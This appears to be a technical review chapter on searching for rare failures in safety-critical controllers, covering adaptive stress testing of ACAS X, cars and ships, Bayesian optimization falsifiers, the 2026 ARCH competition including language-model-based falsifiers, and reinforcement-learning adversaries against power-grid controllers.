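Lee and colleagues tested the ACAS X controller, which the US Federal Aviation Administration supplied as a compiled program that kept its internal state hidden between calls. They therefore designed a search that needs to control only the simulator's random number generator.

A *seed* is the number that starts such a generator, and the same seed always produces the same draws. The adversary picks a seed, and the simulator uses it to draw a disturbance from the disturbance model. The simulator then returns the disturbance's probability, the miss distance and whether a failure has occurred. The adversary never handles the disturbance. To return to an earlier state, the adversary restarts the simulator and replays the seeds that led to that state in the same order. This works only if every random process in the simulator draws from that one generator.

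The search itself is a form of *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree of partial runs and spends more effort on the promising ones. Each node of the tree is the sequence of seeds used so far. One iteration goes as follows:

1. **Widening.** Start at the beginning of the run. At each node, draw a new random seed if the node has fewer than k·N^α seeds, where N is the number of visits to the node and k and α are settings.
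2. **Selection.** Among the node's seeds, take the one with the highest value of Q + c·√(log N / n). Q is the average reward of earlier runs from that point through that seed, n is the number of times the search has tried it, and c sets the weight on exploration.
3. **Expansion.** On reaching a sequence that is not in the tree, add it as a new node.
4. **Rollout.** From there, draw random seeds until the run ends.
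5. **Update.** Add up the rewards, revise Q for every seed chosen inside the tree, and save the whole sequence if its total is the best so far.

The search needs widening because there are so many possible seeds. If it drew a new one at every visit, it would try each seed only once and estimate Q from a single run. With the settings Lee and colleagues used, k = 0.5 and α = 0.85, the first step has about 320 seeds after 2,000 iterations, an average of about six tries each.

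The selection formula keeps the search from settling on one seed too early. If a node has 100 visits and c is 100, as in their experiments, a seed with 40 tries and an average of −30 scores about 4. A seed with 4 tries and an average of −45 scores about 62, so the search tries the second seed next. The search saves the best sequence separately because the best run usually occurs during a rollout, and the tree does not record rollouts.

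A serious drawback of seeds is that neighbouring seeds produce unrelated disturbances, so the adversary cannot make an error slightly larger. Each new seed is a fresh random draw from the disturbance model, as in Monte Carlo sampling, and the search improves on Monte Carlo only by reusing the early steps of promising runs.

In the three-line example this does not help. One seed determines both the outage and the error, so each new seed has a 6.2 in a million chance of causing the failure, and no earlier step makes it more likely. An iteration draws at most ten new seeds, so after 2,000 iterations the chance of having found the failure is at most about 12 per cent, no better than with 2,000 random runs.

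A small change to the simulator, drawing the outage with one seed and the error with the next, lets the search keep an outage and redraw only the error. Finding the first outage takes about 100 runs on average and finding a large enough error takes about 160 more, so the search needs about 260 runs at best, compared with 16,000 for random sampling. This improvement depends on dividing the failure into stages and having a miss distance that shows progress after the first stage.

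A real grid would be harder still, because a line that fails once a year has a probability of about 1 in 105,000 of failing in a given five-minute step. Even if a tree search had reached a state in which that outage would start a cascade, it would still have to sample the outage by chance.

### Choosing the disturbances directly

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) replaced the tree with a neural network. The network takes the state of the simulation and outputs the mean of a normal distribution for each disturbance, and the adversary samples from these distributions. Training shifts the means towards disturbances that earned more reward. In the three-line example, a network with a yes-or-no output for outages could learn to open a line nearly every time, although the reward would still include a penalty of log 0.001 for each opening. The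 rarity of an outage would then still lower a path's score but would no longer make the path slower to find.

This approach needs a simulator that accepts disturbances from outside. AdaStress, an AST software package available under NASA's open-source licence, has a black-box interface that sets only the seed and a gray-box interface that gives the search direct access to the random variables.

Koren and colleagues compared the two searches on a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The adversary controlled the pedestrians' acceleration and the amount of noise in the car's sensors. Each score below is the sum of the step rewards along the collision path, and a score closer to zero means a more likely path.

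| Scenario | Simulator steps, tree search | Simulator steps, network | Score, tree search | Same path without sensor noise | Score, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian | 491 million | 0.8 million | −131 | −71 | −62 |
| One pedestrian, starting two metres further back | 1.85 million | 0.8 million | −38 | −15 | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians | 1.61 billion | 1 million | −161 | −104 | −52 |

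The network found a more likely path every time, which is a stronger argument for it than the step counts. Koren and colleagues report that it used under 1 per cent of the tree search's simulator steps, but this is true of only two scenarios, and in the other the figure is 43 per cent. The tree-search counts are also averages over 100 runs multiplied by 100, to represent the effort needed for confidence in the result. In the 43 per cent scenario, a single tree search reached its first collision after about 18,500 steps, far fewer than the network needed to finish training.

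Some of the gap in the scores comes from how Koren and colleagues measured likelihood. They replaced the log-probability with −log(1 + M), where M is the distance of a disturbance from its average in standard deviations, and this penalises small noise heavily. An error of 0.1 standard deviations at each of 100 steps lowers the score by 9.5, but under a normal distribution it would lower the log-probability by only 0.5. Tree search only draws seeds, so it cannot reduce noise to exactly zero, and this measure penalises it more than the true likelihood would.

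The substitute can reverse the ranking of two paths. It gives a total penalty of 1.39 to two errors of one standard deviation in separate steps, and 1.10 to a single error of two standard deviations, so the single large error looks more likely. Under the normal distribution, the penalties are 1 and 2, so the two small errors are more likely. A tester who wants the most likely path should use the log-probability itself.

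Leftover noise also lowers a failure path's likelihood in the three-line example, even with the correct measure. A failure found by random draws will have some error in all ten steps, and its outage step will usually have an error somewhat beyond −2.5. Its log-likelihood averages about −24.6, compared with −19.2 for the best path. Removing the noise makes the path far easier to read, because only the outage and the misreading remain. It doesn't make the failure any more real, and a run with exactly zero error in nine steps will never occur.

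### One answer out of many

Ten paths tie as the most likely in the three-line example, since the outage and the misreading can fall in any of the ten steps. The search returns one of them, with a score of −19.2, which is the logarithm of a density and not a failure probability. One path is enough here because all ten expose the same weakness, the controller's reliance on a single reading. If the controller had a second, unrelated flaw whose most likely path scored −21, that path would be about a sixth as likely, and the search would not be expected to report it until the developers had repaired the first flaw.

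*Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* reports that AST tends to find the same types of failure repeatedly, as well as failures that the system could not have avoided. In two of the three pedestrian-crossing scenarios, for example, the pedestrian walked into the car, and Koren and colleagues concluded that those collisions gave a designer nothing to fix. Only the scenario in which the pedestrian started further back revealed a defect in the driving model, which ignored anyone who had not yet stepped onto the road. They suggested counting only collisions for which the car was responsible, which requires a formal definition of responsibility.

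Newer search methods are designed to find more varied failures. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) combines predicted risk with a term that favours realistic scenarios and spreads the tests across different kinds of failure. In driving, robot manipulation and four-legged walking tasks, it found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other adaptive methods. However, it addresses a slightly different problem, because it uses stand-ins that are easier to test, such as simulators, to choose which scenarios to run on a target system that is harder to test.

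Lee and colleagues obtained variety in a simpler way, by starting the search from many different situations and sorting the failures by hand.

### Near-collisions in a collision-avoidance system

ACAS X monitors nearby aircraft and tells the pilot to climb, descend or limit the vertical speed, usually 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) explains that its logic is a large table. The designers wrote a probabilistic model of how aircraft move and assigned penalties to collisions, alerts and reversed instructions. Dynamic programming then worked backwards from the moment of possible collision to find the advice with the lowest expected penalty in every situation. The computation took about ten minutes on one processor thread, and the system consults the table once a second. ACAS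 X is therefore an optimised controller, but not a neural network trained by trial and error.

Lee and colleagues defined failure as two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The miss distance was the distance between the aircraft at their closest point. The adversary controlled how the pilots flew, drawing on a statistical model fitted to radar recordings of US airspace. The simulated pilots obeyed ACAS X's instructions perfectly, after five seconds for the first instruction and three seconds for later ones. The sensors had no noise, so the search could not find failures caused by faulty measurements.

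A study of the collision avoidance system ACAS X used adaptive stress testing to search 100 two-aircraft encounters, with 2,000 iterations each, and 18 of the searches found a near-collision. In one, ACAS X told a pilot to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before the pilot responded. The pilot then began climbing from below the other aircraft and towards it. ACAS X reversed the instruction, but too late to prevent the near-collision.

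Other failures required unusual flying. In several, a pilot first manoeuvred against the instruction and then obeyed it. In others, two aircraft flew level at different altitudes until one suddenly accelerated towards the other as they were about to pass. Lee and colleagues judged this even rarer than their model implied, because the real system warns pilots with an earlier traffic alert, which the simulator left out. AST had therefore ranked these paths using a disturbance model that was wrong in the situations that led to failure. Changing ACAS X to prevent such failures would also mean more alerts in ordinary flights, because the system would have to intervene earlier.

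The three-aircraft searches started with the aircraft evenly spaced on a circle and heading for its centre. Of 100 searches with 1,000 iterations each, 25 ended in a near-collision. Several of these had the same cause. ACAS X decides which aircraft climbs and which descends by exchanging messages between pairs. When there are three, one can receive contradictory messages from the other two, and it then normally stays level while they pass above and below. In these cases, all three received contradictory messages, so none moved out of the way.

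This path also had a much higher density than the others. One example had a density of 5.8 × 10⁻⁷, nearly six billion times that of another three-aircraft failure, in which one aircraft was trapped between two others. The comparison is fair because the two runs were nearly the same length, at 38 and 39 seconds. The developers already knew about the coordination flaw and were working on it. But the search found it without any information about how the controller worked, which is good evidence that the method finds real design flaws.

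Lee and colleagues also gave tree search and Monte Carlo sampling the same computing time on 100 two-aircraft encounters. Equal time is a fairer test than equal numbers of runs because it includes the time tree search spends on bookkeeping. Tree search found more near-collisions as computing time increased, while Monte Carlo sampling found none at any of the time limits they tried.

The result is consistent with the three-line example, in which seeds gave no advantage. An aircraft encounter lasts up to 50 steps, and each small turn or change of speed brings the aircraft a little closer. The search can keep a good beginning and improve on it, using the closest distance to measure progress. A sudden outage does not develop gradually, so the aviation result carries over best to disturbances that build up over time, such as drifting demand on a heavily loaded grid.

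The find rate of 18 per cent measures how often a search found a near-collision, not how often ACAS X fails. In about six million ordinary simulated encounters, a later prototype had a near-collision in about 1.7 of every 10,000. In the 82 searches that found nothing, either no near-collision was possible from the starting position or the search missed it. In a follow-up, *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues searched for encounters that the older system handles but ACAS X fails.

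In each of these failures, two aircraft came too close and the encounter ended without disabling anything else, so none was a cascade. The experiments show that AST can find rare failures in an optimised controller whose internals the testers cannot inspect, but they do not show how well it would search for failures that spread through a network.

### Ships, sealed modules and a reusable adversary

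AST has since spread beyond aviation. *Planetary Exploration 3.0* (2026), a roadmap for adaptive space systems, lists it as a way to steer simulations towards rare conditions and notes that NASA centres are exploring related methods. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) recently applied an event-based version, EB-ASTv2, to ships in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*.

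The simulator is a co-simulation in which each part of the ship, such as the rudder, engine or collision-avoidance system, is a separate sealed module.

The adversary steers two other ships towards the ship under test by placing up to five intermediate waypoints for each. Every new waypoint can change the ship's direction by at most 30 degrees. The adversary makes a decision only when a ship comes within 300 metres of its current waypoint. In earlier maritime studies, adversaries that adjusted the steering at short fixed intervals produced jerky, unrealistic courses. A previous version of the method with a single adversarial ship found only near-collisions.

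Because the modules' states are hidden, the same observation can come from different situations. Sitorus and colleagues therefore gave the adversary a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from earlier observations. They trained it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. Tree search with replayed seeds would also have worked with hidden states, but it starts again for every situation, and they wanted a reusable adversary.

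Their reward departs further from AST. A collision earns zero and a run without one earns a penalty that grows with the remaining distance, much as before. But the step reward does not include the probability of real ships' behaviour. One part favours smooth courses by scoring each change of direction against an assumed bell curve, and another rewards steering towards an interception. The resulting collisions look plausible, but the reward does not specifically favour the most likely ones. By the definitions of Corso and colleagues, this is closer to falsification than to most-likely failure analysis.

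Sitorus and colleagues trained each adversary on 100 traffic situations for 10 million decisions, then counted how many of 100 situations ended with the ship under test in a collision. They compared recurrent PPO with ordinary PPO and with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that learns from stored experience and rewards varied behaviour.

| Adversary | Mean collision rate, five training runs | Standard deviation | Range | Mean training time |
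|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent PPO | 66.8% | 2.2 points | 64–69% | 5.4 days |
| Ordinary PPO | 65.2% | 5.0 points | 58–71% | 6.0 days |
| Soft actor-critic | 51.8% | 5.4 points | 43–57% | 7.1 days |

There is little evidence that memory helps the adversary. Recurrent PPO leads ordinary PPO by 1.6 points, but the standard error of that difference is about 2.4 points, so five runs are too few to show which is better. The recurrent adversary's results varied less, which is useful when each training run occupies 64 processor cores for most of a week. However, five runs are also few for judging spread. Both versions clearly beat soft actor-critic.

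The rates are also weak evidence of how good the search is in general. The adversaries were scored on the same traffic situations they trained on, so their performance on new traffic is unknown. Sitorus and colleagues did not compare them with randomly placed waypoints either. The collision-avoidance system was deliberately simple and reacted to only one threatening ship at a time, a known weakness that two adversarial ships are well suited to exploit.

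The results of individual cases depended heavily on the algorithm. In one case only soft actor-critic caused a collision, because the ship under test was much faster than the others and only a sharp turn could intercept it. In another, both PPO versions succeeded and soft actor-critic failed. In two other cases all three failed, and Sitorus and colleagues found that the starting positions and speeds made an interception infeasible. Ships are unusual in allowing such a check, since simple geometry shows whether one can reach another. Grid testers rarely have an equivalent check when a search finds nothing.

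The last experiment tested whether an adversary trained against one controller works against another. The original system avoided other ships by turning to starboard, and the modified one turned to port. The adversary's collision rate fell from 68 per cent against the original system to 19 per cent against the modified one. Sitorus and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 10 million decisions, choosing one of the two systems at random for each run, and its collision rate reached 55 per cent.

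The drop to 19 per cent gives little reason to think the modified system was much safer, because it still turned by a fixed angle and reacted to one ship at a time. A developer who retrained a grid controller and tested it with the old adversary could see a similar drop in failures and mistake it for an improvement.

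## Bayesian optimization and other searches over a few parameters

Adaptive stress testing chooses a disturbance at every time step, and in the pedestrian-crossing study even the more efficient search took about 800,000 simulator steps. If one simulator run takes an hour, a tester can do perhaps a few hundred runs. The tester can instead describe the whole disturbance sequence with a few parameters and choose their values carefully for each run. *Bayesian optimization* is the best-known way to choose them. It fits a *surrogate model*, a fast statistical approximation of the simulator, to the runs already made, then uses the model's predictions to pick the next run.

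### From a sequence to a few numbers

Three numbers can describe an outage: its start time, its duration and the fraction of the line's capacity it removes. A week-long demand curve in five-minute steps has 2,016 values, so the usual approach is to set the curve only at a few evenly spaced times, called *control points*, and interpolate between them.

*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) gives an example with a simulated car whose speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds of a 50-second run. Seven control points set the throttle and three set the brake, so ten numbers define each run. With full throttle at the first three control points and none afterwards, the car peaks at 119.6 in those 20 seconds and passes. With full throttle at all seven, it reaches 120.2 and fails. The fourth control point, at 25 seconds, affects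 the result even though it comes after the first 20 seconds, because in the first run interpolation starts lowering the throttle towards it from about 17 seconds.

The encoding also affects how hard a failure is to find. The ARCH-COMP contest runs most problems under two sets of rules. The first lets each team choose its own encoding, and the second holds the inputs constant between fixed moments, when they may jump. One requirement is that a car must stay in first gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. In Khandait and colleagues' 2026 results, random sampling violated this requirement in 1 of 10 trials under the first set of rules. Under the second, it succeeded in all 10, after about 20 runs on average. Sudden jumps in throttle and brake presumably cause quick gear changes.

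A search can find only scenarios that its parameters can represent. If a tester sets demand once an hour and interpolates, no run will contain a five-minute spike. The choice of which line goes out is also hard to search, because line numbers are labels rather than quantities. Lines 41 and 42 may be at opposite ends of the country, so testers can't infer the result for one from the result for the other. They can run a separate search for each line on a short list, but this takes a lot of computation when the list is long.

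### The loop

Bayesian optimization repeats four steps:

1. Run the simulator on a few randomly chosen settings and compute the robustness score of each run.
2. Fit the surrogate model to all the scores so far.
3. Use an *acquisition rule*, a formula that rates every untried setting, to choose the next one.
4. Run the simulator there. Stop if the score is negative, and otherwise return to step 2.

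The surrogate is usually a *Gaussian process*, which assumes that nearby settings have similar scores. A function called the *kernel* says how quickly the similarity fades with distance. A common choice is

k(a, b) = s² · exp(−(a − b)² / 2ℓ²),

where s is the typical size of the variation in the score and ℓ is the distance over which one run remains informative about another. For any untried setting x, the Gaussian process gives a predicted score μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x):

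μ(x) = m + kᵀK⁻¹(y − m)

σ²(x) = s² − kᵀK⁻¹k

Here m is the score assumed before any run, y is the list of observed scores, K holds the kernel values between every pair of runs, and k holds those between x and each run. The standard deviation is zero at a setting already tried and grows with distance from it.

Ramezani, Šehić and colleagues (2022), in *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems using Bayesian Optimization*, compare several acquisition rules. One of them, the *lower confidence bound*, picks the setting with the smallest value of

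μ(x) − β · σ(x).

The search can therefore choose a setting because the model predicts a low score there or because the model's prediction there is uncertain. A larger β shifts the search toward unexplored settings. Ramezani and colleagues use β = √(0.125 · log(2j + 1)), where j is the number of runs so far, which gives about 0.45 after two runs and 0.81 after a hundred.

### The loop on the three-line example

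Suppose one of the three lines has already opened, and the search chooses only the measurement error e, in standard deviations. The score is the controller's reading minus 100 megawatts, which equals 20 + 8e and reaches zero at e = −2.5. The search has no access to this formula. It can try any multiple of 0.5 between −4 and 4, and it starts with runs at 0 and 2. The settings are s = 20 megawatts, ℓ = 2 and β = 0.5, and m is 28, the average of the two starting scores.

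| Run | Error e | Predicted score | Standard deviation | Lower bound | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | start | | | 20 |
| 2 | 2 | start | | | 36 |
| 3 | −2 | 18.4 | 14.8 | 11.0 | 4 |
| 4 | −3 | 5.7 | 7.3 | 2.0 | −4 |

For run 3, the model predicted a lower score at −1 (16.7) than at −2, but the uncertainty there was also smaller, which gave a lower bound of 12.8. The uncertainty was largest at −4, but the prediction had moved back towards the average of 28, and the bound was 15.6. The rule chose −2 as a compromise between a low prediction and high uncertainty. The result lowered the predictions on that side, and run 4 found a failure.

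Four runs is far fewer than the 160 or so that random draws from the error's normal distribution would need. Most of the saving comes from ignoring that distribution. Errors between −4 and −2.5 make up 19 per cent of the range, so picking values uniformly at random from the range would find a failure in a little over five runs on average. The drawback is that the failure at −3 is not the most likely one, since an error of −2.5 is about four times as likely. A tester who wants the most likely failure has to keep searching after the first one.

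### When the score jumps

The loop did well because the score changes smoothly with the error, whereas the load-loss score from the earlier comparison stays at 0.15 until the failure and then drops to −0.60.

With the same two starting runs, both scores are 0.15, so the model predicts 0.15 everywhere and the rule picks the setting with the largest standard deviation, which is −4. The run there fails, but this is luck, because the failures happen to lie at the edge of the range. If they had been in a narrow band in the middle, the search would have spread its runs over the range with no guidance.

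The model also misplaces the boundary between safe and failing errors. With these settings, its smooth curve through 0.15 at e = 0 and −0.60 at e = −4 crosses zero at about e = −1. Errors below that point occur about 15 per cent of the time, whereas errors below the true boundary occur 0.6 per cent of the time. A failure probability estimated from this surrogate after three runs would therefore be more than 20 times too high.

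Ramezani and colleagues note that ordinary Bayesian optimization struggles to learn anything credible when the score is constant over large regions or has discontinuities. Cascades produce both, and a learned controller adds more jumps because a slightly heavier load can change which line it switches. The nearest equivalent among the published benchmarks is a gearbox, where the gear is a whole number. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues found that scores based on the gear got stuck at fixed levels such as 0.5. Their search, which uses a language model, found no violations of two of the four gear requirements in ten trials of 100 runs each.

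### Searching for the boundary as well as the failure

An obvious way to handle a jump in the score is to stop assuming that the score is smooth and model only whether each run failed. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) does this. It still uses a Gaussian process as the surrogate, but passes its output through a logistic curve to predict a probability of failure f̂(x) between 0 and 1.

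Each round makes three runs, and each run has its own acquisition rule:

- *Exploration* picks the setting where σ(x) is largest, to find failures in regions that no run has visited.
- *Boundary refinement* picks the largest value of f̂(1 − f̂) + 0.1σ. The product f̂(1 − f̂) peaks where f̂ = 0.5, which is where the model cannot tell failure from success.
- *Failure sampling* draws a setting from the disturbance model p(x), restricted to the region where the model predicts failure or comes close to it.

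For exploration and boundary refinement, Moss and colleagues multiply the quantity by p(x)^(1/αt), where t is the round number and α is a constant. This keeps the early search among likely disturbances. The exponent shrinks each round, so the search gradually covers unlikely ones too. At the end, they take the failed run with the highest p(x) as the most likely failure and use the surrogate's failure region to estimate the total failure probability.

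The boundary rule suits the three-line example, where the jump in load loss does it no harm. If an error of 0 is known to be safe and an error of −4 to fail, testing where the model's prediction is least certain roughly halves the interval each time. Runs at −2 (safe), −3 (fails), −2.5 (fails), −2.25 (safe) and −2.375 (safe) leave a gap of an eighth of a standard deviation, with the most likely failure at the −2.5 end.

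Moss and colleagues used images from a flight simulator to test a neural network that detects runways in camera images. The search varied the aircraft's angle of approach and its distance from the runway, and a failure was an image in which the network missed the runway. The search found 571 failures in 999 runs, compared with about 6 expected from random draws from the disturbance model. The estimated failure probability was 0.58 per cent, and estimating it to within 10 per cent by random testing would take about 17,000 runs. The true probability for this network is unknown, but on three artificial problems with known answers the method's error was below 1 per cent after 999 runs.

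The comparisons within the paper are less one-sided than the headline result. On one of the three artificial problems, an evenly spaced grid of runs fed to the same surrogate was almost as accurate, with an error of 0.3 per cent against 0.1. Moss and colleagues also tested different combinations of the rules on another problem, with 90 runs each time. Using all three rules reduced the error in the failure probability only slightly, from 4.4 per cent with exploration alone to 3.6 per cent, but the most likely failure it found was about eight times as likely as the one found by exploration alone. Failure sampling alone produced the most failures, in 71 per cent of its runs, but its error in the probability was 22 per cent, so the number of failures a search finds is a poor measure of how well it has mapped them.

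All of these tests had one or two parameters.

### The 2026 ARCH competition

The falsification contest is a broader comparison, in which teams ran ten trials of their tools on each requirement, with at most 1,500 simulator runs per trial. They reported how many trials found a failure and how many runs the successful trials needed. Two of the benchmarks have neural-network controllers. In one, the network moves a levitating magnet to a position that the tester sets, and the magnet must settle close to that position soon after every change. In the other, a recurrent network must keep the pressure in a steam condenser between 87 and 87.5 during the last five seconds of the run, while the tester can vary the input only between 3.99 and 4.01.

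The eight entrants fall into four rough groups.

*Optimizers* use the score directly to guide the search. Ψ-TaLiRo's main entry uses Bayesian optimization, and Part-X, another algorithm in the same toolbox, puts statistical bounds on the share of inputs that fail. ForeSee works on one part of the requirement at a time. ATheNA applies simulated annealing to a mixture of the robustness score and a score that an engineer writes by hand for each requirement.

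*Surrogate-refinement tools* can model more than the score. ARIsTEO fits a simple equation that predicts the system's outputs from its recent inputs and outputs, then searches this fast model for a failure and tests that failure on the real simulator. If the simulator does not fail, ARIsTEO adds the new run to its data and refits the model. FlexiFal uses a decision tree that predicts the score. FalCAuN allows only a few input values, such as a throttle of 0, 50 or 100, so that it can learn a finite-state machine, which it checks for paths that violate the requirement.

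CRLFal is a reinforcement learning tool whose agent chooses the input piece by piece during the run. The agent's reward measures how much the latest piece of the run contributed to violating the requirement.

GLLMPro uses a large language model, OpenAI's GPT-5, to propose inputs. Each prompt contains the requirement, the names and ranges of the inputs, and the scores of earlier runs. The model returns up to eight candidate settings. A filter removes any that are malformed, out of range or already tried, and the simulator runs the rest.

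The table gives results under the fixed rules, where FalCAuN was not entered. Each cell shows the number of successful trials out of ten and, in brackets, the mean number of runs in those trials. The speed requirement is the one from the car example, and the gear requirement is like the one above, but for fourth gear. The last column repeats the magnet requirement with a looser tolerance, which makes it harder to violate.

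| Tool | Car speed | Fourth gear | Magnet | Magnet, looser tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0 | 10 (48) | 10 (277) | 4 (358) |
| ARIsTEO | 0 | 10 (31) | 10 (129) | 1 (305) |
| ATheNA | 0 | 10 (119) | 10 (53) | no result |
| CRLFal | 10 (31) | 10 (23) | no result | no result |
| FlexiFal | no result | 10 (103) | no result | no result |
| ForeSee | 8 (473) | 10 (40) | 10 (127) | 5 (809) |
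| GLLMPro | 10 (1) | 10 (161) | 10 (158) | 10 (170) |
| Ψ-TaLiRo | 5 (1,132) | 10 (37) | 10 (76) | 0 |

Khandait and colleagues named no winner, and the table supports that decision. Random sampling needed fewer runs than three of the seven tools on the gear requirement. On the magnet, every tool that reported a result beat random sampling, but on the looser version Bayesian optimization found nothing while random sampling succeeded four times. That comparison is a little unfair to Ψ-TaLiRo, which spreads its 1,500 runs over all the requirements of a benchmark. ATheNA's 53 runs on the magnet make it look better than it is, because its engineers wrote the extra score after reverse-engineering the model, which someone testing a sealed controller couldn't do. The contest's checking program also failed to confirm the failures that ARIsTEO and ATheNA found on the magnet. Khandait, Lyu and colleagues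 (2025), in *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report*, had inspected such cases by hand a year earlier and found them genuine.

No entrant broke the steam condenser's requirement in 2026, but a tool called FReaK, which did not enter that year, had broken it in all ten trials in 2025, after 45 runs on average. The 2026 result is therefore weak evidence that the recurrent network is reliable. FReaK fits a linear model of the system's behaviour in a transformed set of variables, then uses an exact solver to compute the input that brings that model closest to violating the requirement. It was the best entrant on 20 of 21 requirements in the comparison that Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues compiled from the 2025 results.

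### What the language models are doing

GLLMPro violated the speed requirement on its first run in all ten trials, while random sampling never did in ten trials of 1,500 runs each. No numerical optimiser could reliably succeed on the first run, because it has no information at that point, whereas a language model can use the meaning of words such as "throttle" to choose its first input.

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues tested this explanation with LLM-Falsifier, another tool built on the same idea. When the prompt listed the inputs only by number, a small model needed 25 runs on average to break the speed requirement and never broke it in one of the ten trials. When the prompt gave the signal names and the requirement, the same model needed 1.4 on average. This is good evidence that the names matter, but the reason is unclear, because the benchmark has been public for years and a language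 model's training data may have included it and inputs that break it.

The advantage disappears where names carry little information. On the magnet benchmark, LLM-Falsifier found a failure in only one of ten trials, at run 97 of the 100 allowed. Random sampling under the same rules succeeded in every trial, after 39 runs on average. A grid falls somewhere between the car and the magnet in how informative its names are. "Demand in the north" suggests something to vary, but no textbook gives the value that will make a particular network choose the wrong switch.

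Language models are also slow to generate proposals. LLM-Falsifier's strongest model took 82 seconds per run on the car benchmark. In that time, the newest Grid2Op version discussed earlier could simulate about 50 weeks of a 118-bus grid with a passive controller. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues recommend their method mainly when each simulation takes a lot of computation, and Bayesian optimization is also useful mainly in that case.

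### Too many parameters

Ramezani and colleagues put the practical limit of one standard form of Bayesian optimization at about ten parameters. This is largely because the number of runs needed to cover the space grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Dividing each parameter's range into tenths and running every combination once takes 10 runs for one parameter, 1,000 for three and 10 billion for ten. A surrogate needs fewer runs when the score is smooth, because each run also gives information about the neighbourhood around it, but these neighbourhoods cover a shrinking share of the space as parameters are added.

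Adding parameters also moves the unexplored space to the edges. In one dimension, 10 per cent of the range lies within 5 per cent of an end. With ten parameters, 65 per cent of the space has at least one parameter that close to its limit, and with forty it is 98.5 per cent. An acquisition rule that rewards uncertainty will then spend most of its runs on extreme settings. Testers sometimes want this. Ramezani and colleagues report that corner settings, such as full throttle with no braking, break many benchmark requirements. But it wastes runs when the failure needs moderate demand and a badly timed outage.

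The surrogate's computing time rises as well. Fitting a Gaussian process to n runs takes time proportional to n³, so fitting ten times as many runs takes a thousand times as long. Moss and colleagues evaluated their final surrogate on a 500 by 500 grid, which is 250,000 predictions for two parameters. The same spacing would take 125 million predictions for three parameters and more than 60 billion for four, and they warn that the grid may not scale.

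Signs of this trouble are that the chosen settings pile up at their limits, the best score stops improving, and the surrogate predicts new scores no better than the average of the old ones would. The clearest sign is that random sampling over the same ranges does as well with the same number of runs. Something like this may have happened in the ARCH results. The magnet benchmark has three parameters under the fixed rules, and Bayesian optimization needed about a quarter as many runs as random sampling. The car benchmark has at least 14 parameters, because the throttle and brake may change every five seconds. On one of its requirements, which links engine speed to road speed, Bayesian optimization succeeded in 6 of 10 trials and random sampling in all 10. The looser magnet requirement does not fit this pattern, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

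One remedy is to model only part of the space. A method called TuRBO fits its Gaussian process inside a *trust region*, a box around the best setting found so far. It doubles the box after a series of improvements and halves it after a series of tries without improvement. When the box becomes too small, the method starts again with a new one. Ramezani and colleagues found that TuRBO beat ordinary Bayesian optimization and older optimisers on the benchmarks that were hardest to break. Shrinking the box also helps with jumps, because a small enough box may lie entirely on one side of a jump.

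If the simulator is fast, the tester can skip the surrogate. Kim (2026), in *ROBOGATE*, tested a scripted controller for robot arms over eight parameters, with runs of 1 to 15 seconds. After 20,000 evenly spread runs on two arms, Kim placed 10,000 more on one of them, in the ranges where between 30 and 70 per cent of runs had succeeded. The whole campaign took under 14 hours on one graphics card. After the second stage, a risk model fitted to the results ranked a random failure above a random success 78 per cent of the time, a modest improvement on 75 per cent before it. The arm given the extra runs had also failed two-thirds of its evenly spread runs. For a controller that fails once in 100,000 runs, the first stage would probably find no failures, leaving the second with no range to target.

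## Adversaries trained by reinforcement learning against grid controllers

An adversary trained by reinforcement learning decides what to do at every step, so it can wait until a line is heavily loaded and then cut it, whereas a Bayesian search fixes the whole disturbance before the run starts. The neural adversary in the pedestrian-crossing study also chose its disturbances step by step, but its reward penalised improbable ones. Most adversaries in the grid literature have no such penalty and learn to end the run as early as they can.

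### The adversary's decision problem

The tester freezes the controller's weights and treats the controller as part of the simulator. Each step then has four parts:

1. The adversary observes the grid's flows, generation, consumption and connections.
2. It disconnects a line or does nothing.
3. The simulator computes the new flows.
4. The controller responds, the simulator moves to the next state, and the adversary receives its reward.

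Because the controller no longer changes, the adversary faces an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. Its reward is usually the controller's reward with the sign reversed. In the grid competitions, the controller receives a positive reward for each step without a blackout, reduced by the cost of energy losses and redispatch. The adversary therefore gains most from causing an early blackout, and a little from making operation more expensive.

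Fischer, Memmen and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Resilience Learning*, set up an early version of this contest on a simulated grid. Their attacker and defender interact only through the grid, and neither is told that the other exists. They wanted tests that adapt to the defender, unlike scripted tests, and that can be repeated exactly, unlike attacks by people.

The three-line example shows how this reward differs from AST's. Suppose the adversary chooses the outage and the measurement error, and loses one point for every step the system survives. Opening a line in the first step with an error of −2.5 standard deviations ends the run at once. An error of −6 earns the same reward, although it is about three million times less likely. AST would subtract 3.1 for the first error and 18 for the second. AST's reward is also the same whichever of the ten steps the attack comes in, whereas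 this adversary always attacks in the first.

Grid studies limit the adversary with a budget instead of a probability. *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (Pan, Lee and colleagues, 2021) limited the adversary to cutting one line every 50 steps. The adversary chose from about a sixth of the lines, after the experimenters had removed those whose loss blacked out the grid immediately. On a 59-line grid, this rate amounts to roughly 200 outages per year for each line the adversary could attack, compared with about one in the outage data discussed earlier.

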